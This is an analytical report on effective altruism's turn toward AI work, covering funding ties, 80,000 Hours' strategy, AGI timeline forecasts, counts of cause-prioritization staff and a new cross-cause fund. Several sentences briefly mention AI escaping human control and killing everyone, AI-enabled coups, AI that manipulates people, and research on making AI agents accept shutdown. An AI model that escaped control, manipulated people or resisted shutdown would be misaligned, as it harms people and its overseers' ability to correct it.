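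The ties are much older than Anthropic's listing. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. They see a lasting tension between working on safety and helping leading companies build more capable AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for the company at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. People who move between such organizations may bring useful knowledge, but they can also become reluctant to criticize former colleagues or future employers.

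The charge has caused bitter arguments within the movement. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* accused members of being on the industry's "money and glory payroll" and called trying to influence them pointless. One reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, partly because of the author's earlier posts. Another agreed that some effective altruists were making the danger worse by working on AI development, but thought it unfair to blame everyone. A third cited a poll in which only 5% of the forum users surveyed wanted to accelerate AI.

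The poll is good evidence that ordinary members aren't uncritical supporters of the AI industry. It is weaker evidence about organizations, because a director who privately wants a pause may still avoid a campaign that would upset the main donors. Officials in Washington attacked the movement for warning so loudly about AI's dangers, which suggests it has not gone quiet. But nobody can yet know how groups will behave once shares in AI companies fund a large part of their salaries.

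Some donors and organizations have taken precautions. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, a spokesperson said. But if the nonprofit uses the shares to pay for grants, its budget will still depend on Anthropic's success. Anthropic says its public benefit fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, though this may also rule out some advocacy for stricter laws. IAPS doesn't accept corporate money, but its rules would let an Anthropic employee donate shares unless IAPS judged that the gift threatened its independence.

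## Was the shift justified? The arguments

Funding may explain part of the shift to AI, but it doesn't show whether the shift was justified. 80,000 Hours made the fullest public case for the shift in March 2025. Its argument rests on four premises: AGI may arrive within years, there is little time to influence it, few people work on the risks, and 80,000 Hours can bring more people into that work.

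Those four premises don't justify dropping other causes, because working on an urgent, neglected and solvable problem can still be a worse use of someone's year than working on malaria or caged hens. The argument needs a fifth premise, that work on AI does more good than the work it replaces. 80,000 Hours believed this too, and thought that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI. It didn't think everyone should work on AI, and it called its strategy a bet that might fail.

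| Premise | Main objections |
|---|---|
| AGI may arrive within years | Progress could stall, or AI could change society slowly |
| People have only a short time to influence it | Some problems will matter long after the first AGI |
| Few people work on the problem | AI safety has much more money than it did, while other problems that AI raises have little |
| These organizations can help | Recruits may end up in work that does little good, or that speeds up AI |
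| AI work does more good than the work it replaces | Other causes keep much of their value, and few people have made the comparison |

80,000 Hours also accepted that its change would leave other causes more neglected. One organization's shift has a small effect, but if many organizations reason the same way in the same few years, each will underestimate how much work on those causes the others are giving up.

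### Would AI make other work pointless?

Some people defend the fifth premise by arguing that powerful AI will either finish the work of other causes or wreck it, so nobody needs to compare those causes with AI. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team often heard this argument at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, including from people who had begun to doubt their own projects in other fields. In 2025 the team published an essay on three versions of it.

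The optimistic version of the argument is that AI that does what people intend will soon cure malaria and end factory farming, so anyone working on these problems now is wasting their time. The team replied that the same reasoning would make AI safety research a waste of time, because if superintelligent AI will do all research better than people can, that includes safety research.

That reply works against some AI safety research but not all of it. An aligned AI can't do the research needed to build the first aligned AI, so people have to do it first. Research needed only later could wait. Other causes also have work that can't wait. An AI that faithfully serves people who like cheap meat could make factory farms bigger and more efficient, so animal advocates may need to change public attitudes, and the text that AI systems learn from, before those systems become powerful.

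Factory farming also shows how hard it is to predict what AI will solve. The team argued that even if AI invented a cheap way to grow meat from cells, companies would need years to build the factories. A reader answered that investors made rich by AI could pay for many factories at once, which might take only a couple of years. The team conceded this but pointed instead to social and legal barriers. They argued that people may not want to eat the new meat, and that existing meat companies will use AI to protect their business.

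No industry defends malaria, so AI may achieve more against it than against problems that an industry does defend. But a good treatment helps only if governments and charities deliver it. The team cited an estimate that political failures would cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, even though excellent treatments for HIV already exist.

The argument hardly matters for work that produces results quickly. Bed nets last about three years, so, as one reader pointed out, donors have no reason to stop buying them unless they expect AI to beat malaria within about four years. The argument matters more for a charity planning hospitals for 2045.

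On the pessimistic version, AI that escapes human control will probably kill everyone, and then nothing else we do will have mattered. How much this reduces the expected value of work on other causes depends on how likely it is. Toby Ord once put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. A one-in-ten chance would reduce the expected value of a project in another cause by about 10%. The reduction would be 90% if the chance were nine in ten, but few people who work on AI safety are that pessimistic.

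According to the third version, people in other causes should save their money and wait, because AI will change the world too much for present plans to survive. The team answered that a field that stops work loses its experts, and that the same uncertainty undermines many AI projects. It also cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 forecast that the century would probably end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government. One failed forecast about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered after 1945, and some of today's plans may similarly outlast the arrival of AGI.

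### Pointless or just less important?

The team answered only the claim that AI makes other work useless or nearly useless. It said comparing the overall value of causes was too big a task for the essay. One reader objected that it had left out the main argument. The reader thought most other work was about as valuable as before, but AI work was almost always worth more.

Another reader proposed a middle position, in which AI cuts the value of other causes by 50% to 90%. Hayley Clatterbuck, one of the Rethink Priorities researchers, didn't want to replace one general rule with a milder one, because AI can also make other work more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients for biological weapons add only a little safety now, because most would-be attackers don't know how to make the weapons. If AI supplies that knowledge, the controls will matter much more.

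A general discount would also change fewer decisions than it seems to. If someone thinks a malaria project does 20 times as much good per dollar as an AI project, cutting the malaria project's value by 90% still leaves it twice as good. Someone who thinks the AI project is a thousand times better, as the 80,000 Hours scores implied in 2016, would choose it without the discount. A 90% discount would change the choice only for people who put malaria ahead by less than a factor of ten.

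Most of the disagreement is therefore about the comparison the essay left out. A third reader worried that people would use the essay to ask whether AI had made their project useless, when they should ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere. That is a fair warning to a health charity, and it applies equally to an AI group that has never compared its work with anything else.

One reader had the impression that funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. Clatterbuck deferred to this reader on the facts, but suggested that if funders keep a fixed budget for all catastrophic risks, AI funding can grow only if funding for the others shrinks. The evidence for a decline is mixed. Philanthropic funding for nuclear policy had halved, but Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2025.

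### Reardon's charge and Koehler's reply

The movement had set out to ask how to do the most good, and Matt Reardon, who posts on its forum as Mjreard, worried that its leading organizations were now treating the question as answered. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, he wrote that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done".

Reardon feared that people who put off their real goals while they gain influence would forget what they wanted the influence for. He didn't object to AI work or to organizations that drop the movement's language to win allies. One of his examples was a reading in an introductory course by BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety. The reading covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers he considered most serious. He had met people who finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about human extinction.

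If Reardon is right, there is less reason to believe that these organizations can help. Sending a thousand people into AI safety achieves little if most of them work on minor problems. The Worldview Investigations team raised the worse possibility that work meant to make AI safer could bring dangerous AI sooner. But Reardon's evidence was mostly personal impressions, and he said he had fictionalized the retreat that opens his essay. By October 2025, BlueDot also had a course on AGI strategy with readings on AI-enabled coups.

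Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that nobody can aim directly at "the good", so every organization has to pick something more concrete that should lead to it. 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes in any promising field and now aims at people who help AGI go well. She agreed with Reardon that what people do within AI safety matters enormously, and said the analysis was not done.

In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argued that her team should keep teaching the movement's ideas and ways of thinking. This was her own view, though it helps shape the website's strategy. One of her examples from inside the organization was her team's plan for the website, which was to make readers aware of how powerful AI might become, teach them to think impartially and about scale, and help them change jobs. Doing all three would make the site more complicated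 and lose some readers, but otherwise people might jump into any job with "AI safety" in the title. Another example was that Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had spent several weeks considering which AI problems most needed more people, including coups, the rights and welfare of digital minds, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Koehler answers the charge that 80,000 Hours has forgotten why it works on AI, but she is less convincing on whether the organization would notice if it had picked the wrong cause. When its advisers helped people enter many fields, they kept learning about them. An organization that aims only at AGI learns a lot about which AI jobs matter and much less about the fields it gave up. Bowerman's weeks of research compared AI problems only with each other, so they could not have led him back to global health.

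Koehler has also said that shorter timelines leave less time for open-ended debate and make it more important to act under uncertainty. She thought it reasonable to be sad about this, but also legitimate to respond to the evidence. By contrast, a reader of Reardon's essay argued that people in a hurry need somewhere to check experts' quick judgements more than people with plenty of time do, because they rely on those judgements.

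### MacAskill's wider agenda

William MacAskill agreed that AI should reshape the movement, but he thought people were defining AI work too narrowly. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, from October 2025, he proposed that the movement take on the whole transition to a world with AGI while continuing its older work. He wrote that he kept meeting people who thought the movement had done its job by spotting AI early and could now fade away, and others who wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and encouraging people to give.

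His longer list of causes included:

- AI character, meaning how AI systems should behave and whether they should simply follow instructions or have values of their own
- the welfare of AI systems, and their economic and political rights
- coups and other ways a few people could use AI to take power
- AI that manipulates people, and AI that helps them reason and cooperate
- the governance of space

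He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement might work mainly on problems outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more over time.

MacAskill favored the newer problems largely because they were more neglected than AI safety. This weakens the premise that few people work on AI safety, at least by comparison. By his account, fellowships were training a steady supply of safety researchers, and some employers offered them about $1 million a year including shares, while the newer problems had almost no training programs. He thought that people who moved into these problems would generally do more good than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance. But he admitted that the newer fields could not yet absorb many people, much as with AI takeover risk in 2014. MacAskill's group, Forethought, studies several of these problems, and he said he was unusually keen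 on them.

He also pointed out that very short timelines weaken the case for some AI work. A typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student recruited in 2025 would start in 2028, which is too late to help much if AGI arrives that year. Several of the newer problems will still matter after people have solved alignment or failed to, so new recruits would have more time to contribute to them.

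If the movement adopted his list, somebody would have to decide how much each problem deserves. Jakob Lohmar, the Oxford doctoral student who had argued that 80,000 Hours should keep advising across causes, asked whether ranking AI welfare against AI-enabled coups would count as comparing causes. It would if they are separate causes, but not if both are part of a single cause, AI. In the discussion of *Doing Prioritization Better*, David Moss of Rethink Priorities accepted that the labels are partly a matter of choice. But he thought the movement as a whole is not comparing causes if nobody looks outside one broad area.

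Most funders still treat AI as one unit, so in practice ranking the problems on MacAskill's list is mainly within-cause prioritization. It would become cause prioritization if funders gave each problem its own budget, as Longview has begun to do with its digital sentience fund. The work would be much the same either way. To weigh the welfare of AI systems against the risk of a coup, researchers need disputed moral estimates like those they use to compare chickens with people. This work would preserve some of the skills of cross-cause research, but it would not show whether a donor should move money from AI to malaria.

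Lohmar hoped that researchers could combine separate rankings. If one ranking puts farmed animals above people alive today, and another puts wild animals above farmed animals, then wild animals also come above people alive today. Rethink Priorities replied that this rarely works in practice, because researchers in different fields measure results in different units and accept different kinds of evidence.

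Lohmar also noted that MacAskill mostly urges people in his essay to invest in the new causes, though a longer list makes it more valuable to find out which ones are less promising than they look. Noah Birnbaum, the Chicago student organizer, made the related point that people tend to enter fields like digital minds and space governance because the numbers involved are enormous, but this is true of all these fields, so it doesn't help in deciding how to divide money among them.

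### Is AGI still close?

The premise about timelines looked weaker in the months after 80,000 Hours announced its strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, had a median forecast of 2028 in April 2025. By November he had pushed it back to around 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

Kokotajlo then moved in the other direction, bringing his median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is a step short of AGI: an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

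By mid-2026 the forecasters' dates were slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple calculation. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies, which is a gain of 1 if the gain is the speed multiple minus 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation would mean working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, they would take about 21 months, until spring 2028.

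The starting speedup is very uncertain. A study by the evaluation group METR found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought its sample biased this estimate downward. Anthropic's employees estimated an average speedup of 4 times in April 2026, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 delays the predicted date by only about a year. The growth rate matters more, because a doubling time of ten months would push the date to around the start of 2030.

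The mid-2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the real dates could be later. The forecasters said they had not made this clear before. One of the three forecasters gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. They also judged that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had described.

80,000 Hours' argument for the shift requires only that AGI by 2030 be plausible, and it still is. But Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts moved by a year or more in each direction within about 12 months. An organization would get little done if it changed its mission after every such revision, but if it ignored them all, its mission would fit the actual timeline only by luck.

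Some people reject the premise altogether. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, predicted a financial crash far larger than the collapse of FTX and hoped it would make effective altruists rethink. A year later the crash had not come, and Anthropic had just listed its shares at a record valuation. But share prices are weak evidence for either side, because AI companies could earn vast sums without building AGI, and their shares could crash even if AGI were close.

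The premise that few people work on the problem has held up less well. Coefficient Giving's AI grants are on track to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, so money is much less scarce than when 80,000 Hours made its decision. Good founders still seem scarce, which supports the case for an organization that recruits people more than the case for one that raises funds.

### The value of being able to change course

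MacAskill said he planned to focus on AI for about five years and then reassess. He also expected that if AGI did not arrive within ten years, its chance of arriving in any later year would fall sharply, because investment in AI could not keep growing at its current rate. If that happens, a movement that has let go of everyone who understands other causes would have to rebuild that expertise before it could respond.

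The value of continuing research on causes depends partly on how sure people already are, and it is worth nothing to someone who is certain. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) asked what readers would need to know before giving away $20 million. People raised dozens of questions, including how much more money each cause could use well and whether a future in which AI goes well for people would also go well for animals. But Peter Wildeford, the Rethink Priorities co-founder who had moved to AI policy, replied that he knew exactly how he would spend the money and had no particular questions.

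For anyone less certain, even a small chance of a better decision can be worth a lot when the budget is large. *Doing Prioritization Better* put Open Philanthropy's giving at about $750 million a year. Suppose a team that compares causes costs $2 million a year, and has a 10% chance each year of finding a better use for a tenth of that money. Suppose also that the money would do 50% more good there. The expected gain is:

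0.10 × $75 million × 0.5 = $3.75 million

In this example, the team is worth nearly twice its cost, even though it changes nothing in nine years out of ten. The example counts only one year of better grants, so the team would pay for itself even if timelines are short. Under the same assumptions, the team would be worth $10 million at Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 budget of $2 billion.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion changes with less generous ones. If the funder ignored half of the team's advice, the gain on the smaller budget would be about $1.9 million, slightly less than the team costs. The gain would be the same if a quarter of the recommendations were wrong and each mistake did as much harm as a good recommendation did good. A comparison team is therefore a poor investment unless a funder with a large budget is willing to act on its findings.

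MacAskill makes a similar argument using economists' formula for output, V = A × K^α × L^(1−α). V is the good the movement does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. He thinks α is below 0.5 for work on the long-term future. If it is 0.3, doubling the money increases the good done by only 23%, while doubling A doubles the good done. MacAskill warns that he isn't an economist, and nobody knows how to double A. But the formula shows why better judgement becomes more valuable as the movement gets more money.

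For now, many of the largest choices between causes seem to rest on intuition and judgement. Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that people often divide money between causes by intuition, theoretical arguments or a rough sense of what feels right. He has an incentive to say this, because he runs an organization that raises money to research these choices. But Coefficient Giving also relies on its leaders' judgement of how credible each worldview is when it divides its budget.

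Not every organization needs its own team to compare causes. 80,000 Hours could reasonably specialize in AI if other groups kept comparing causes and it listened to them. The risk comes from many organizations specializing at once, because comparison teams would be difficult to rebuild. Researchers who know enough about both malaria and AI to compare them are hard to find, and a new team may need a year or two before a large funder trusts its advice.

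## How much research comparing causes was left

Teams that compare causes are hard to rebuild, so it matters how many people were still doing this work when 80,000 Hours turned to AGI in March 2025. *Doing Prioritization Better*, by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team, estimated the number, mostly with figures from that month. It found the equivalent of about 222 full-time staff doing prioritization of any kind at ten organizations. Of these, the equivalent of fewer than 24 full-time staff compared whole causes or projects from different causes.

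### Ten organizations in March 2025

The figures below are full-time equivalents (FTEs).

| Organization | All types | Within-cause | Cause | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 60.5 | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 36.1 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| GovAI | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 20.6 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
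| EA Funds | 7.1 | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 5.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambitious Impact | 4.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Published total** | **221.55** | **198.1** | **19.5** | **3.95** |
| **Share** | **100%** | **89.4%** | **8.8%** | **1.8%** |

The published totals contain a small error. The last two columns add up to 19.55 and 3.9, so Longview's 0.05 was probably added to the wrong total. The error doesn't change the percentages.

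Most of the estimates began with staff pages. The team counted the researchers on GiveWell's website, leaving out research operations staff. For Animal Charity Evaluators, it subtracted four operations staff from about 16 employees. Ambitious Impact, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, had three permanent researchers plus fellows and contractors.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, took more arithmetic. It had 22 staff outside operations, 20 affiliates whom the team counted at 15% of full time, and 30 fellows a year who each stayed three months:

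22 + (20 × 0.15) + (30 × 0.25) = 32.5

The team rounded this down to 32. Open Philanthropy's 59 consists of about 45 grantmakers and 14 people in research or prioritization jobs. The team called all these numbers rough and briefly checked some of them with the organizations.

Rethink Priorities had 3.3 of the 3.9 full-time-equivalent staff doing cross-cause research. Three were on its Worldview Investigations team, and its survey researchers made up the other 0.3. The remaining 0.6 was at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. None of the funders or donor advisers in the table had anyone doing this work, even part-time.

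### What changed when 80,000 Hours narrowed its mission

80,000 Hours has five within-cause FTEs in the table only because the team reclassified everyone after the March announcement. Before that, it would have put three FTEs under cause prioritization, one under cross-cause and one under within-cause. Two of the three cause prioritization FTEs were web staff who researched and ranked problems, and the third was the combined time that leaders and others spent on questions such as how much AI safety matters.

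Under the old classification, the two comparative types together made up 12.4% of all prioritization work. The table shows this and three other recalculations.

| Assumption | Comparative FTEs | All FTEs | Comparative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 23.45 | 221.55 | 10.6% |
| 80,000 Hours classified as before | 27.45 | 221.55 | 12.4% |
| Global Priorities Institute removed | 7.05 | 200.95 | 3.5% |
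| Institute removed, 80,000 Hours as before | 11.05 | 200.95 | 5.5% |

By these figures, the 80,000 Hours decision cut the number of people comparing causes by about 15%. Among the nine organizations outside the university, it cut the number by more than a third, because few of the others did any of this work.

80,000 Hours' decision may not have reduced cross-cause prioritization. The one cross-cause FTE it lost was the web team's work comparing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of problems, which sounds like ranking causes. If that work is counted as cause prioritization instead, cross-cause prioritization stayed at 3.9 FTEs. 80,000 Hours had also lost one of its problem researchers in 2024, so its capacity was shrinking before the announcement.

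### Two closures at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute, which supplied about four-fifths of the FTEs in the cause column, closed at the end of July 2025. Between the 80,000 Hours announcement and that date, the total for comparative research fell from 27.45 FTEs to 7.05. The institute accounted for 16.4 of the 20.4 FTEs lost, and 80,000 Hours for the other four. Rethink Priorities had 5.2 of the remaining 7.05, mostly in a team with only about six months of funding.

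Most of the institute's research bore only indirectly on where a donor should give, though. The team that made the count noted that the institute generally didn't compare specific causes or projects. It worked on the assumptions behind such comparisons, in philosophy, economics and psychology. The publications listed on the Global Priorities Institute's closing page include Greaves and MacAskill's case for a strong form of longtermism and Thorstad's papers challenging the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. A donor choosing between malaria and AI would benefit from reading both, but would still have to work out what they imply for any particular charity.

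The institute's row adds up to 20.6 FTEs. The estimate that 15.8 of these went to cause prioritization seems high, especially since many of the later papers were about AI takeover, how to make AI agents accept being shut down, and digital minds. Some of the capacity also survived. The institute had only 16 full-time researchers, so its 19 affiliates and scholars must account for the remaining 4.6 FTEs or so, and many of them probably had jobs elsewhere and could continue their research.

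The institute gave no public reason for closing. A former director, who had resigned earlier for personal reasons, had written that funding was harder to get than before, but that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder. Open Philanthropy had supported the institute in February 2023 and later recommended two grants worth about $3.1 million for its operating costs. The grants came from Open Philanthropy's budget for global catastrophic risks, an awkward source of funding for research that might favor another cause. None of this establishes that the institute ran out of money or that its funders had shifted to AI.

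More is public about the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, too early to appear in the count. The institute said in its closing statement, quoted by 404 Media, that the Faculty of Philosophy had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the institute's complaint about "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research.

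The Future of Humanity Institute helped develop the ideas behind longtermism, but it was no longer a major source of comparisons between causes. A 2020 forum essay, *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, already described the institute as heavily focused on AI and noted that it had set up GovAI. GovAI later became independent, and its 32 FTEs are the third-largest entry in the within-cause column.

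The two closures hardly count as shifts to AI, because one seems to have come from a dispute with a university faculty and the other remains unexplained.

### How far to trust the count

The ten organizations were a convenient selection, which the Worldview Investigations team described as illustrative. The selection left out Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can, which work across several causes. Including them would have added mostly staff working within individual causes, but perhaps also some work comparing causes.

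The Worldview Investigations team also works for one of the ten organizations, the one with the most cross-cause staff, so it has a stake in the result. But it was at least as well placed as anyone to say how it divides its own time. Outsiders estimated the figures for the other organizations from job titles, so those estimates are the most likely to be wrong.

A bigger problem is how broadly the team defined prioritization within a cause. It counted all of GovAI's staff outside operations, although researchers who study how to regulate AI don't necessarily rank priorities. In the Rethink Priorities row, it also counted 15 FTEs at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, while acknowledging that prioritization is only part of the institute's work. Without these 47 FTEs, the comparative share rises from 10.6% to 13.4%.

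The classification of Open Philanthropy's staff affects the comparative share even more. Open Philanthropy had about seven people working on cause prioritization in global health and five in catastrophic risks. The team put all 12 in the within-cause column, because each group compared options inside one broad area. Yet it counted Longview's staff time as cause prioritization when they were dividing a fund among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's five catastrophic-risk staff presumably dealt with much the same choice, so the two classifications are inconsistent. If all 12 count as comparing causes, the comparative share is 16%.

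Jakob Lohmar made the general version of this objection when he discussed the count with David Moss. He pointed out that with only three causes, most work is bound to fall within one of them. If animal welfare were split into farmed and wild animals, a study comparing the two would count as cause prioritization, even though the research itself would be the same.

Moss replied that a finer division might not change much, because researchers who compare plant-based meat with corporate campaigns still aren't comparing either with nuclear security. He added that very narrow causes start to resemble projects, because analysts can estimate the cost-effectiveness of a particular animal campaign but not of "animals" as a whole. Lohmar answered that people usually treat the choice between present and future generations as cause prioritization, even though both fall under human welfare.

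Lohmar concluded that the result was probably robust, though he wanted the exercise repeated with about 15 causes. Reclassifying Open Philanthropy's 12 people is a crude version of that test, and it still leaves 84% of the work within single causes. The exact percentage is not very informative, but only very different definitions would make comparing causes a large part of what these organizations did.

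FTEs also measure effort rather than influence. The team thought most cause prioritization in the movement was probably informal, done by individuals deciding where to work or give. A foundation's leaders may spend only a few weeks a year deciding how to split money between AI and global health. That would add very little to the table's FTE count, even if the decision moved more money than all the Oxford philosophers' published work.

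### How much would be enough?

The team suggested that the movement "may well be radically misallocating" its prioritization efforts, but didn't propose a better split. It listed eight considerations that would favour one type of research over another, several of which depend on how much causes and projects vary.

In an invented example, projects in one cause do between 5 and 15 units of good per dollar and average 10. Projects in a second cause average only 4, but a few do 60. Someone who ranks causes by their average will pick the first and achieve at most 15 units per dollar, while someone who compares individual projects will find the ones that do 60. If every project in the second cause did between 3 and 5, ranking the causes would be enough and would take much less work. Researchers don't know which case is closer to the truth, and the team pointed out that finding out would probably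 require some cross-cause research.

For people already confident that AI is the top priority, spending 10% on comparing causes might be too much. But the team also argued that rapid technological change is a reason to re-examine causes quickly, and fast progress in AI is an obvious example.

One reader thought the team had missed the main reason to stay within a cause, which is that many uncertainties cancel out. Someone comparing two chicken campaigns can ignore how much a chicken's welfare counts, because the answer affects both equally. That uncertainty remains when the comparison is between a chicken campaign and a malaria charity. The reader's example put a chicken's moral weight between 0.01 and 0.9 of a human's, a ninetyfold range, and uncertainty about the malaria charity adds to this.

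Moss replied that specializing does not reduce this uncertainty, since a donor who gives everything to malaria has still taken a position on chickens without examining it. He is right, but the reader's point does limit what more comparison could achieve. Ten more researchers would not necessarily narrow a ninetyfold range, and a funder might reasonably pay for better evidence on malaria, where the answers are clearer.

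### Did the pivots cause the shortage?

Even with 80,000 Hours classified as before, 87.6% of the work was within single causes rather than comparing them. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators accounted for 51 of the within-cause FTEs, and they played no part in the turn to AI. GiveWell looked at other causes, such as education, in its early years, but it settled on global health long before 2022. Open Philanthropy, the largest entry, had organized its staff around separate causes for years.

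The growth of AI work diluted the share of research that compared causes. GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Longview's AI staff came to about 50 FTEs. Without them, and if 80,000 Hours had still been comparing causes, the share would have been about 16% instead of 10.6%, but five-sixths of the work would still have been within causes.

People were complaining about the shortage well before ChatGPT. The writer of *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, who had run London's effective altruism community from 2013 to 2017, went looking for such research in 2020 and found "a massive gaping hole". The essay scores the movement out of ten on five kinds of work:

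- basic investigation and comparison of possible causes: 5
- how the ranking changes under different ethical views: 0
- how to prioritize with political power or media influence instead of money: 2
- evidence on policy and economic growth, beyond what randomized trials can test: 1
- practical, better-evidenced work on the long-term future: 6

The total is 14 out of 50, or 28%. These figures are one person's impressions from published plans, without interviews at all the organizations. Still, according to the essay, 80,000 Hours had already settled on a set of priority career paths, and GiveWell had repeatedly failed to widen its research because it lacked staff.

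The essay also suggests why the gap persisted. A big funder that researches causes can act on the results itself, and a career adviser can pass them on to its readers, but a new research group with neither money nor an audience has to persuade someone else to use its work. Existing groups, meanwhile, tend to decide which cause they think is best and then specialize in it. GiveWell had done this with global health, and 80,000 Hours later did the same with AGI, when it was one of the few organizations still comparing causes.

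The count can't show how fast research comparing causes declined, because nobody made a similar count for 2020 or 2022. It also misses two organizations that had changed before March 2025. The Legal Priorities Project had dropped its research on ranking causes for lawyers, and the Forethought Foundation, which funded academics in this field, had shut down. The pivots therefore probably reduced this research by more than the four FTEs at 80,000 Hours, though it was already scarce.

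### Changes since March 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. The Worldview Investigations team had asked readers whether it should keep the figures up to date. One replied that the original was very valuable but an update wouldn't be unless something major changed, such as five new organizations of similar impact appearing. The institute with most of the cause prioritization staff closed within months.

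Other changes would barely affect a recount. Open Philanthropy wound down its cause prioritization team for catastrophic risks in mid-2025 and moved most of the staff to other jobs there. The team's last leader explained that it hadn't really done cause prioritization in the usual sense and that the specialists in each program knew their fields better than the team did. The counterpart team in global health and wellbeing continued and was hiring in 2026. Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the Worldview Investigations team had cited as its example of Longview comparing causes. EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, though some of its managers planned to keep making grants part-time, including through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

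All three had given people a reason to weigh AI against pandemics or nuclear war. The count treats catastrophic risks as one cause, so it would record at most the loss of Longview's 0.05 FTE. Comparison among these risks has probably declined more than repeating the count would show.

The London School of Economics (LSE) has announced a Global Priorities Research Group, a partial successor to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, to study how individuals and institutions should allocate resources. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher from the Oxford institute, leads it. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertises two four-year postdoctoral posts, whose holders must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda. The ability to do research on transformative AI is "desirable but not essential".

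If Mogensen works on this full time, the group adds two to three FTEs, compared with 20.6 at the Oxford institute. Together with the 7.05 FTEs left after the closure, comparative work would make up between 4% and 5% of the total, assuming nothing else has changed since March 2025. The true share may well be lower, because Longview and other groups have hired more AI specialists since then.

The LSE group is also likely to work on foundational questions, as its predecessor did. PhilEvents lists the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* at LSE in December 2026, on the ethics of transformative AI, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and other basic questions about setting priorities. The speakers include Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, who both published with the Oxford institute.

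## The Cross-Cause Fund: an attempt to rebuild comparison across causes

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities opened the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Rethink Priorities researchers had found that only 2% of the movement's prioritization work compared projects across causes, and the new fund uses such comparisons to allocate money. Its donors leave the choice of cause to a mathematical model and the people who set its inputs, whereas donors to EA Funds pick a cause themselves.

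Rethink Priorities (2026) argued at the launch that nobody can hold so many moral views, risk preferences and cost estimates in their head and apply them consistently. A published model at least lets critics find the number they disagree with and change it.

### The eight funds

| Cause area | Funds in the model at launch |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | GiveWell's All Grants Fund, Lead Exposure Action Fund |
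| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund, and two funds at The Navigation Fund, one for farm animals generally and one for cage-free campaigns |
| Catastrophic risk | Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, Longview's Frontier AI Fund, Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) |

Rethink Priorities compares funds because it doesn't have the staff to assess many individual projects, which the funds' managers already do. According to its *Methodology*, it chose funds that it trusted to make good grants and for which it could find or model cost-effectiveness data. It also favoured funds that early users were likely to be considering.

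The model doesn't yet cover climate change or the protection of democracy, though Rethink Priorities is assessing both. It also leaves out research, so the team can't yet use the fund to study some of the questions that most affect where the money goes. Vasco Grilo, a forum user who examined the model closely, asked about recommending studies that would reduce the biggest uncertainties, such as how the welfare of different species compares. Laura Duffy, one of the researchers, said the model might include research later.

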